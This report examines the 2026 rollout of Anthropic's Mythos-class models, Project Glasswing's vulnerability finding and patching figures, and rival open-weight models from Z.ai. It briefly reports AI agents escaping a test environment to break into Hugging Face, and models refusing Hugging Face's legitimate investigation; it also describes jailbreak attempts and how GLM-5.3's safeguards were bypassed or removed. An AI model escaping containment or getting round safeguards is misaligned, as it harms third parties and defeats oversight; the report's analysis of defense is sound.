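On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with new safeguards. It released the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, to organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as roughly equal to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and charged less than half as much for it. Mythos Preview itself never became generally available, consistent with what the company had said in April.

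Fable 5's safeguards rely on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for risky requests. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities into a rival model, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic expected these switches in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

The public therefore got the model 63 days after the announcement. Partners who had started early had a head start several weeks longer than that. Those who joined on June 2 had a head start of at most a week, and less if they needed time to meet the security requirements.

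Anthropic consistently made general release depend on safeguards. In April it said it first had to get better at detecting and blocking the model's most dangerous outputs. On May 22, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that it was holding the model back because no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards. On June 2 it said it still had to develop them. A week later it described them as robust enough for general release. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, gave the same reason for the timing in an interview for *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026).

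Anthropic never made completed patches a condition of general release. By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. Under its 90-day rule, a maintainer who received a report on the day Glasswing was announced had until July 6 to fix the flaw. Fable 5 came out 27 days before that deadline.

This order of events is defensible if the safeguards work. Fable 5's classifiers stop the public from using the model to find a flaw but, unlike a software patch, don't remove it. In June, the evidence that the safeguards work was good but incomplete. Outside testers, who were offered rewards, spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably gets around the safeguards) and didn't find one, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks nobody can rule out such methods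 entirely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

The change between June 2 and June 9 is still odd. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months, so it was probably close to finishing when it wrote that it had not yet developed them. It also had commercial reasons to hurry. Nolan points out that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the release. Nothing suggests that the filing changed Anthropic's judgment of the safeguards, but the company that judged them also profited from the release.

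The release also didn't end the defenders' special access. A US government order took both models offline on June 12, and Anthropic kept the split after they came back. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September it offered Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. In October Anthropic opened an expanded program to applications from security teams, with three levels of access, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. The public waited 63 days for the model, but the early-access window for its full cybersecurity abilities has become a permanent vetting system.

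### Who should choose the insiders?

A week after the launch, Bruce Schneier objected to how much Anthropic was deciding on its own. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, published on Schneier on Security, he accepts that the company was trying to act responsibly and compares its restraint to the kind of disclosure that security researchers have long asked for. But he argues that a private company with limited staff and expertise was choosing which critical systems to defend first. If it overlooked the software in a hospital or a power grid, people with no say in the choice would suffer. He wants internationally coordinated rules for independent audits and expects regulation eventually.

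Anthropic can reply that somebody had to choose quickly and that its first list was sensible. It has a reason to favor Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to its models, but anyone trying to protect many people at once would have included them anyway. Anthropic was also more open than the chip makers were in 2017, when nobody was responsible for the full list of insiders. It named the launch partners, though it declined to name the 150 organizations that joined in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

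The White House's objection in April showed that Anthropic wasn't entirely free to decide for itself either. But the objection only weakly answers Schneier, because the public learned of it from anonymous officials and its immediate effect was to keep about 70 companies waiting.

In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model. One advantage would be that outside auditors wouldn't have to worry about losing access if they published unflattering results. Glasswing's partners, who supply much of the public evidence about the model, may have a similar worry. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work, but it was still running the access program itself in October.

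### Claims that outsiders could not check

Other critics doubted the claims about the model. Starry Hope's *Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing*, a blog's account of the debate, reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned against accepting Anthropic's figures without false-alarm rates and more detail on how people had reviewed the findings. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI researcher, called the announcement "BS from self-delusion."

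Schneier had the same concern as Khlaaf. Anthropic had reported that its contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of 198 reports. This shows that the model is good at rating flaws, but not how often it reports flaws in code that has none. Skilled people have to weed out those false alarms, so a high rate would use up much of the labor the model was supposed to save. The hashes don't help establish that rate, because they cover findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

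Some experienced people believed Anthropic from the start, including Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international disclosure standard. Starry Hope quotes her as saying that "it's all very much real." Test results published in May are better evidence, and they are hard to reconcile with LeCun's dismissal. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, and the security firm XBOW found it significantly better than every existing model at exploiting flaws in websites.

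Khlaaf and Schneier got part of what they asked for. By May 22, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the open-source findings that the model had rated serious, and judged 90.6 percent of them to be real flaws. Most of the reviewers worked for six outside firms, but Anthropic had hired them. The model had probably also discarded many weak findings before anyone saw them, since Carlini and colleagues have it check its own reports as a last step. The false-alarm rate of its unfiltered output is therefore still unknown.

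Schneier also mentioned that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. If those models could find the same flaws unaided, attackers already had much of the ability that the window was supposed to keep from them. But a flaw is easier to find after someone has announced where it is, so Aisle's result is weaker evidence than it looks. Carlini and colleagues said that public models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantage was in writing exploits.

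### Who had to wait?

Starry Hope complains that the head start went mostly to the largest companies. Hospital IT departments, regional internet providers and small open-source projects were not among the launch partners, although they would be the most exposed if attackers exploited vulnerabilities before they were patched.

Lack of access to Mythos Preview matters less for widely used software. When Microsoft uses the model to fix Windows, a hospital only has to install the update to benefit, though hospitals are often slow to do that. Anthropic also let open-source maintainers apply for access through a separate program, and it released tools that help security teams find and fix flaws with its public models.

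Schneier's version of the complaint is harder to answer. He expects the model to work best on the kinds of code most common in its training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and the first partners make those products. Without expert help, it would probably do worse on medical devices, industrial controls and the custom software of regional banks. An attacker who knows one of these fields well could provide that expertise. Schneier therefore wanted Anthropic to give controlled access to academic researchers and specialists in such systems.

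The June expansion partly addressed this by adding power, water and health care organizations. But Anthropic estimated in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools, while it had about 200 partners. General release didn't help the others much, because they are likely to get an answer from Opus 4.8 when they ask Fable 5 about a security problem. Penn told Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch, so some legitimate security work would go to the weaker model.

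Access was also uneven between countries. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* gives a partial list from the *Financial Times*: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All are friendly to the United States, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic says most of the new partners provide infrastructure to many other countries and that it plans to expand access much further. It has also said that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, so it is unlikely to offer the model to everyone who runs critical systems. Organizations in excluded countries can install the patches that partners release for shared software, but they can't use the model on their own software.

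### A reported leak on the first day

A small group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. About two weeks later, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the group had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the intrusion affected its core systems.

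CERT/CC warns that each added party makes an embargo more likely to fail, and this seems to apply to models too, because each partner or contractor whose systems connect to the model gives outsiders another possible way in. If the report is right, Anthropic also failed to notice or stop the group for two weeks, even though a hosted model is supposed to be easy to monitor. Attackers would have had more reason than this group to hide their activity.

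The intrusion did less damage than a theft of the model's parameters would have, because Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. But it could not take back anything the group had already learned about unpatched flaws.

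## What was found and fixed during Project Glasswing

Public records give a mixed picture of what defenders did with their head start. By Anthropic's count, open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to them by November 2026. Glasswing's large corporate partners published more than twice as many flaws in their own products as before, and took no longer to fix those reported by outsiders.

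Part of the difference is real, because a company with paid engineers can fix its own code faster than volunteers can fix shared code. The rest comes from which flaws each record includes. Anthropic starts with every possible flaw its models flag and counts how many are patched. A company usually publishes a flaw only when it has a fix, so public records omit flaws it has found but not yet fixed.

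### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

While the partners searched their own products, Anthropic used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source projects. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic gave these figures:

| Stage | Number | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms have tried to reproduce |
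| Judged valid | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms consider real (94.2 percent) |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Valid flaws that maintainers have been told about |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | Findings that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers |
| Total reported | 5,087 | Both kinds of report, across 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers have answered |
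| Known to be patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have since released a fix |

The outside firms had reviewed only about one candidate in six. Their 94.2 percent validity rate is a poor guide to the rest, since Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious. "Valid" is also a broad category that includes flaws somebody else had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code.

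The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported after review. Some of these were duplicates, but Anthropic says it also lacked the capacity to report many flaws it knew were real.

Nearly two-thirds of the reports went out without an outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that these reports may contain false alarms, which take up maintainers' time and never lead to a patch. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that its total of reported flaws fell between October and November, mainly because the company had discovered that many duplicated its other findings.

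By May 22, according to Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects. The patched share doubled from 6 to 12 percent by November, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

### What the patch count misses

The true number of patches is probably higher than 629. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory or telling the finder, so Anthropic has to use Claude to look for the change. The count also leaves out flaws that maintainers fixed before Anthropic's report arrived. Garrity (2026), who works for the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, found 18 of these about five months into the project in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. He expects more such cases the longer findings go unreported, because other people will find and fix the same flaws.

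Garrity also doubts that the findings are as good as Anthropic says, because Anthropic's public ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed flaws (202). This is weak evidence, since Anthropic withdraws an entry not only when it retracts a finding, but also when someone else already knew of the flaw or when an edit to the report changes its hash. His other complaint, that Anthropic's totals didn't match, is harder to dismiss. At the time, Anthropic counted 421 patched flaws in one place and 202 in another. This may be partly because Anthropic withholds most details from the ledger until a flaw's disclosure period ends.

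His comparison of severity ratings is more useful. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. Anthropic replies that maintainers apply their own rules, which the model doesn't have access to. That may be true, but maintainers also tend to know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. A maintainer who considers a flaw minor also has little reason to fix it quickly.

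The outside firms agreed with Claude more often, giving exactly the same rating for 88 percent of 1,868 findings in the ledger. But Anthropic puts findings in the ledger when it has reported them or plans to, and it reports serious ones first, so flaws that the firms downgraded are probably underrepresented. The May figures avoid most of this problem. People had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and they confirmed 62.4 percent as both real and that serious.

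### Reports that passed their deadline

Anthropic wrote in May that progress in software security was now limited by how fast people could verify, report and patch flaws, and no longer by finding them. Several maintainers had told the company they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches.

At that point, serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covered only flaws that maintainers had already patched, and most of the reports were only weeks old, so it did not yet include flaws that would take months to fix.

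All 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22 reached their 90-day deadlines by August 20. Even if all 629 patches known on November 2 had fixed flaws from this group, 967 flaws would still have had no known patch more than ten weeks after their deadlines. Duplicates, false alarms and flaws that maintainers had fixed quietly would lower the real number of overdue flaws, while any of the 629 patches that fixed flaws reported later would raise it.

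On November 16, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not published some high- and critical-severity reports that were past its own deadline, but it did not say how many. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, after which it would publish the reports.

Anthropic had good reason to hesitate, since publishing hundreds of unfixed flaws to pressure already overloaded volunteers would have endangered the software's users. But in the meantime, those users had neither a patch nor a warning.

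### Mozilla's 271 fixes

Firefox is open-source too, but Mozilla employs engineers to maintain it. Mozilla had earlier used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the browser for flaws, which led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws found in Mozilla's first trial of an early version of Mythos Preview, according to a Mozilla statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). That is nearly three times as many as the maintainers of 281 other open-source projects were known to have patched by late May.

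Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that 180 of the 271 were high severity, meaning an attacker could exploit them when someone merely visited a malicious page. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in April, including those found by other means, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws it had seen, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The model's contribution was to find so many in a short time.

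Mozilla also needed reports it could trust. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that only months earlier, open-source projects knew AI-written bug reports mostly as "unwanted slop". Anyone could produce a plausible but wrong report with little effort, and a maintainer then had to spend hours disproving it. Mozilla ran the search itself, so its engineers could decide how many findings to take on and which to check first. A volunteer who receives a batch of reports from Anthropic has less control over the work, even when Anthropic agrees on a pace beforehand.

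### Thirteen companies with the model and 267 without

One browser could be a special case. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) looked at all 176,384 flaws that received a CVE identifier and became public between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appeared only in China's national database. He assigned each flaw to the company whose product it affected, not to whoever found it.

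The treated group consists of Glasswing's twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models. Mosk used difference-in-differences, comparing how much each group's monthly disclosures grew from the six months before the launch to the six months after. If, for example, the Chinese companies' disclosures had risen by 10 percent and the Glasswing companies' by 140 percent, Mosk would have treated the 10 percent as growth that would have happened anyway and attributed the rest, a little more than a doubling, to model access.

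Mosk estimates that access increased the Glasswing companies' disclosures by about 120 percent. Each company had published an average of 29 flaws a month, and access added about 36 more. This estimate weights every company's growth equally. When Mosk instead modeled the raw number of flaws, which gives the largest companies more weight, disclosures roughly tripled.

The averages hide large differences between companies. These are the flaws that some of them published per month:

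| Company | January 2024–March 2026 | April–May 2026 | June–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft (launch partner) | 99.6 | 177.5 | 592.2 |
| Google (launch partner) | 70.0 | 267.0 | 671.0 |
| Apple (launch partner) | 56.3 | 59.0 | 128.8 |
| Linux Foundation (launch partner) | 8.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| IBM (joined in May) | 47.7 | 49.0 | 243.8 |
| Oracle (not a launch partner) | 27.9 | 67.0 | 718.5 |
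| Huawei (barred) | 18.6 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| Tenda, a router maker (barred) | 41.5 | 49.0 | 29.8 |

The extra flaws included serious ones. Disclosures of flaws that can do above-average damage rose about two and a half times, and disclosures of flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely without an account roughly doubled. Disclosures of flaws such as missing permission checks, which are found by understanding what the software is supposed to do, rose about as much as those of memory errors, which a model can confirm by crashing the program.

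Mosk also checked whether the companies were just publishing a backlog of old flaws. A company reserves a CVE identifier when it accepts or confirms a flaw, so a backlog would have meant many new disclosures with old identifiers. Instead, the median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws credited to the companies' own teams rose from about 4 a month per company to 32, which is the most direct evidence that the companies were finding new flaws themselves.

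### Could the companies keep up?

Mosk tested whether the large number of new flaws slowed the companies' repairs, using records from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to vendors. The records show when a vendor received each report and when it released a fix. Mosk found no slowdown at the Glasswing companies relative to other vendors. They may have become a little faster, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions also passed on fixes for flaws in these companies' software as quickly as before, typically within a day.

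Fixing flaws no slower than before is a modest achievement, however, because the companies were already slow. Before the launch, they typically took about 110 days to fix a flaw that the Zero Day Initiative reported, and they fixed only 28 percent within 90 days. The records also include only flaws that vendors eventually fixed and published, so they would not show a growing backlog of unfixed ones.

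There probably was a pile of unpublished flaws. Anthropic said in May that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month, of any severity, by 13 of those partners. Some of these flaws may never become public. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with the model, 400 of them serious, but it normally publishes only about one flaw a month. Customers don't install most of Cloudflare's software, so the company can fix it without telling anyone.

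Outsiders therefore can't calculate what share of these companies' findings has been fixed. If the companies published a count like Anthropic's, it might show a share higher than 12 percent, but it would almost certainly look worse than their current public record.

### Did attackers use the new flaws?

Publishing more flaws also gives attackers more to exploit. Mosk measured exploitation with two catalogs of flaws known to have been used in attacks, one from the US agency CISA and the other from VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of the Glasswing companies' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese companies.

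The share of published flaws that attackers exploited fell by two-thirds, but the number did not fall. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing companies together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share seems to have fallen because the companies published more flaws overall. For example, if a company goes from publishing 100 flaws a month to 250 and attackers still exploit 2 of them, the share drops from 2 percent to 0.8 percent. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established, since it rests on thirteen companies and few exploited flaws.

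The result still eases one worry about finding flaws on this scale, because there is no sign that attackers used the added flaws, at least in the first three months. This is even though the flaws looked about as dangerous as earlier ones, according to a widely used system that predicts which flaws attackers will exploit, and researchers kept publishing exploit code for a similar share of them. Attackers may have had more published flaws than they could use.

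The better outcome is that defenders fix flaws attackers would otherwise have found first. The number of zero-days used against these companies' products should then fall, but so far it hasn't. It may be too early to tell, because most of the zero-days used between April and September were probably prepared before the launch. There are also only about four such cases a month, so the data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

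### Outside researchers moved to other code

Large companies pay outside researchers who report flaws in their products. These researchers couldn't use Mythos Preview, but they now had to compete with company teams that could. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who had found at least one flaw published in 2024. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many as before in code from other companies outside China. They were just as likely as before to find a flaw in a given month, so they didn't give up the work.

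Mosk concludes that the model's benefits spread to other companies through these researchers. That is plausible, but the effect is small. Even for the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on the Glasswing companies' code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw in that code every two years. Some of the decline may also be the end of a trend that started in 2025.

The competition can't have been overwhelming either, because outsiders together reported about three times as many flaws to the Glasswing companies as before. Most of the increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024. Many of them were probably using public AI models, and they evidently found many flaws that the companies' own teams had missed.

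### How much of the rise was due to Mythos Preview?

Anthropic didn't choose its partners at random, and companies of their size might have published more flaws in 2026 anyway. Mosk's best evidence against that possibility is that the partners' disclosures were not rising faster than the Chinese companies' in the months before they got the model. He also repeated the test as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect.

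The Chinese companies are an awkward comparison group in other ways. They are much smaller (even the 27 best-known publish about 5 flaws a month each), and they have to follow China's 2021 disclosure rules. Those rules would distort the result only if the authorities began enforcing them differently around the launch, and Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese companies published more of their own flaws after April, and outside researchers were credited with more finds in Chinese products. When he used only the 27 best-known companies, the estimated increase fell from 120 percent to about 90 percent.

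The increase was only about 40 percent compared with 26 large companies from outside China. Mosk had to end that comparison in May because some of these companies may have joined Glasswing in June. The shorter period probably explains most of the difference from the comparison with Chinese companies, where the gap was also fairly small in the first two months. The group also includes Cloudflare, which did have access.

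Anthropic had also released Opus 4.6 in February, and when Mosk allowed for a separate rise from that month, the increase he attributed to Mythos Preview fell to about 63 percent. That estimate is probably too low, because many partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. OpenAI started a similar program for trusted partners in May, and Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, so for the later months the study is best read as comparing companies with and without access to the leading American models.

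Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks progress in AI, separately found that 21 major organizations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June and about 2,500 in July. Before Anthropic announced the model, these organizations' highest monthly total was about 490. The count uses the same public CVE records as Mosk and many of the same companies, so it confirms that disclosures rose sharply but does little to explain why.

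The rise also spread well beyond Glasswing's launch partners. Based on the monthly totals in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), publishers of every kind disclosed about 8,000 serious flaws in November, nearly five times the 2025 monthly average. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, increased its disclosures more than any launch partner did.

Much of this may be due to more searching rather than a better model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that the partners' usage credits probably paid for much more searching, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one real, low-severity flaw. Mosk's study can't separate the two explanations, because the companies got the model and the credits at the same time. Epoch AI thinks the model's main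 advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter. Those may help defenders more than a longer list of flaws would, because they save time for the people fixing the flaws.

### Who could use the head start?

The companies that gained most had their own engineers and code and a way to ship updates. Anthropic saw the same pattern among customers who used its public models. In the three weeks after it launched a tool that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explained that these businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. It didn't say how serious the flaws were, so the number isn't directly comparable with the 629 open-source patches. But it does show that patching goes much faster when the same organization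 finds and fixes the flaws.

Mozilla's results suggest that having staff to make the repairs matters, not whether the code is open-source. Membership in Glasswing wasn't enough by itself. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, but it supports projects that many different people and companies maintain. After June, it published about as many flaws per month as it had before the launch.

Even where companies fixed their products quickly, users were safer only if they installed the updates, and Mosk's data don't show whether they did. Large companies build their products on open-source code, so a library that a volunteer hasn't had time to fix can leave their customers exposed too.

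Anthropic budgeted up to 25 times as much for usage credits as it donated to open-source security groups. Partners could use the credits to write patches as well as find flaws. But by Anthropic's account, open-source projects were short of people to check reports and release fixes, so paying for more of the maintainers' time would probably have removed more flaws than paying for more searching.

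## Open-weight rivals and government orders in summer 2026

Anthropic could decide when to release its own models, but not how long its partners would stay ahead of attackers. In the summer of 2026, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese company published a model that wrote exploits about as well. That summer the US government also cut off everyone's access to Anthropic's newest models, including defenders', for 19 days.

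### GLM-5.2

On June 16, the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was probably better at cybersecurity tasks than any earlier open-weight model and about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

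CAISI relied partly on ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns some points for triggering the flaw and more for taking control of the program. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent of the points, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 38.1 percent, and Mythos Preview earned 57.2 percent. CAISI had the outer safeguards on the American models switched off for this test, so the public versions would have helped an attacker less than the versions tested.

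The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got similar results. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. But it got only as far as a model almost seven months older in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.2 struggled with long attacks. In its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in one suite, where Opus 4.6 did better, though the two models' overall ability was in a similar range.

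GLM-5.2 gave attackers a fairly good model that nobody could monitor or switch off, but it did not end the early-access window for Mythos Preview. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to work on an exploit in ten ExploitBench tasks. Hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get around its limits, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits seen in real attacks weren't very good, and that most attackers still lacked the skill to use such models on a large scale.

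### GLM-5.3 and a two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights (the model's parameters) for about two weeks. Selected partners would get the model first while the company tested it and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He described the plan as a Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics".

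The table compares GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and with Anthropic's restricted models. Z.ai's figures come from Baptista and Chen and from DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic's figures come from Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026).

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym: finding flaws in source code and confirming that they are real | Z.ai | Not given | 84.5% | Not given | 83.8% |
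| ExploitBench: points earned | Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% | Not given | 78.0% |
| ExploitBench: points earned | CAISI | 21.4% | Not tested | 57.2% | Not tested |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | Anthropic | Not given | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts | Not given |
| Taking full control of other open-source programs, 100 tasks | Anthropic | 0% | 4% | 6% | Not given |

GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. Z.ai also ran a six-hour test, in which GLM-5.3 completed 130 exploit-writing tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. But GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with the older Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. The gap between 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts is small enough to be chance.

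Two weeks gave defenders very little time, since even Glasswing's large companies typically needed months to fix a flaw. Z.ai's partners could have found many flaws in that time, but few of the fixes would have reached users before the weights came out. Z.ai could use the delay to improve its safeguards, but these lose most of their value once people can download the model. The systems it had added to screen requests and monitor the model's work, for example, run only where someone chooses to run them. It also planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publishing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It published them around the end of August.

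### Do small defenders need an open model?

Z.ai argued that a few closed developers should not control the best tools for defense, because open-source developers and small security teams also have to protect their software. It offered to scan open-source projects for free and said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity.

An incident in July supports this argument. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face sought help investigating, safeguards on leading American models caused them to refuse, so it used GLM-5.2. A vetted-access program would have solved the problem only if Hugging Face had already been enrolled, and most organizations don't know in advance that they will need one. Price also matters to small teams. In AISI's tests, a long run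 on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

Still, most small defenders already have plenty of flaws to fix. Open-source maintainers were already struggling with Anthropic's reports, and a free scan from Z.ai would add to their backlog. An open model probably helps a small team more when the team is responding to an attack or checking its own code before release.

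OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Z.ai's launch within three days by warning that open-weight models with cyber skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that such alarm may be exaggerated, because American and British testers had found in July that another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, could not exploit any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench to run code of its choice. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so for an average of 20. But that result is about Kimi K3, and Anthropic's tests soon showed that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits.

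Anthropic published those tests on September 29. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that the models Glasswing was meant to prepare defenders for "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what attackers could do, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too. Vonk adds that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether costs about $1,200, so even much stronger ones would have stopped only people unwilling to spend that much.

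Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making an unrestricted rival look dangerous, but others have confirmed the main point about GLM-5.3's abilities. In mid-September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI's researchers gave the model security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For about $1,000 in computing costs, the model turned them into a working attack, and the researchers did this for six recent releases of the browser.

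### Would an open Mythos have been harmless?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, and more than a month after Z.ai published it, there was little public evidence of new harm. He expected more attacks, but thought they would come from existing trends speeding up.

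By the end of the month, Lambert (2026) was less confident. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he revisited his claim after "Black October", a wave of critical flaws in widely used software such as GitLab. He largely stood by his view but said he was nervous, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes ahead. He also pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, since someone with a Firefox exploit, for instance, still has to get victims to visit a malicious page.

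His comparison between April and September leaves out the fixes made in between. When GLM-5.3 appeared, Glasswing's members had been fixing their products for almost five months, and the public had been installing those fixes. That head start, which a leak in April would have destroyed, may partly explain the quiet September. Black October is weak evidence in the other direction, because a disclosed flaw is not an attack and many of the people finding flaws are defenders. Nobody has shown how many of October's flaws were found with GLM-5.3.

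### How long did Mythos Preview's lead last?

The simplest estimate of the lead is a little under five months, from April 7, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to the end of August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3. Glasswing's earliest partners had started using Mythos Preview several weeks before the announcement, so their lead was closer to six months. On June 2, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and the first open-weight one came out three months later.

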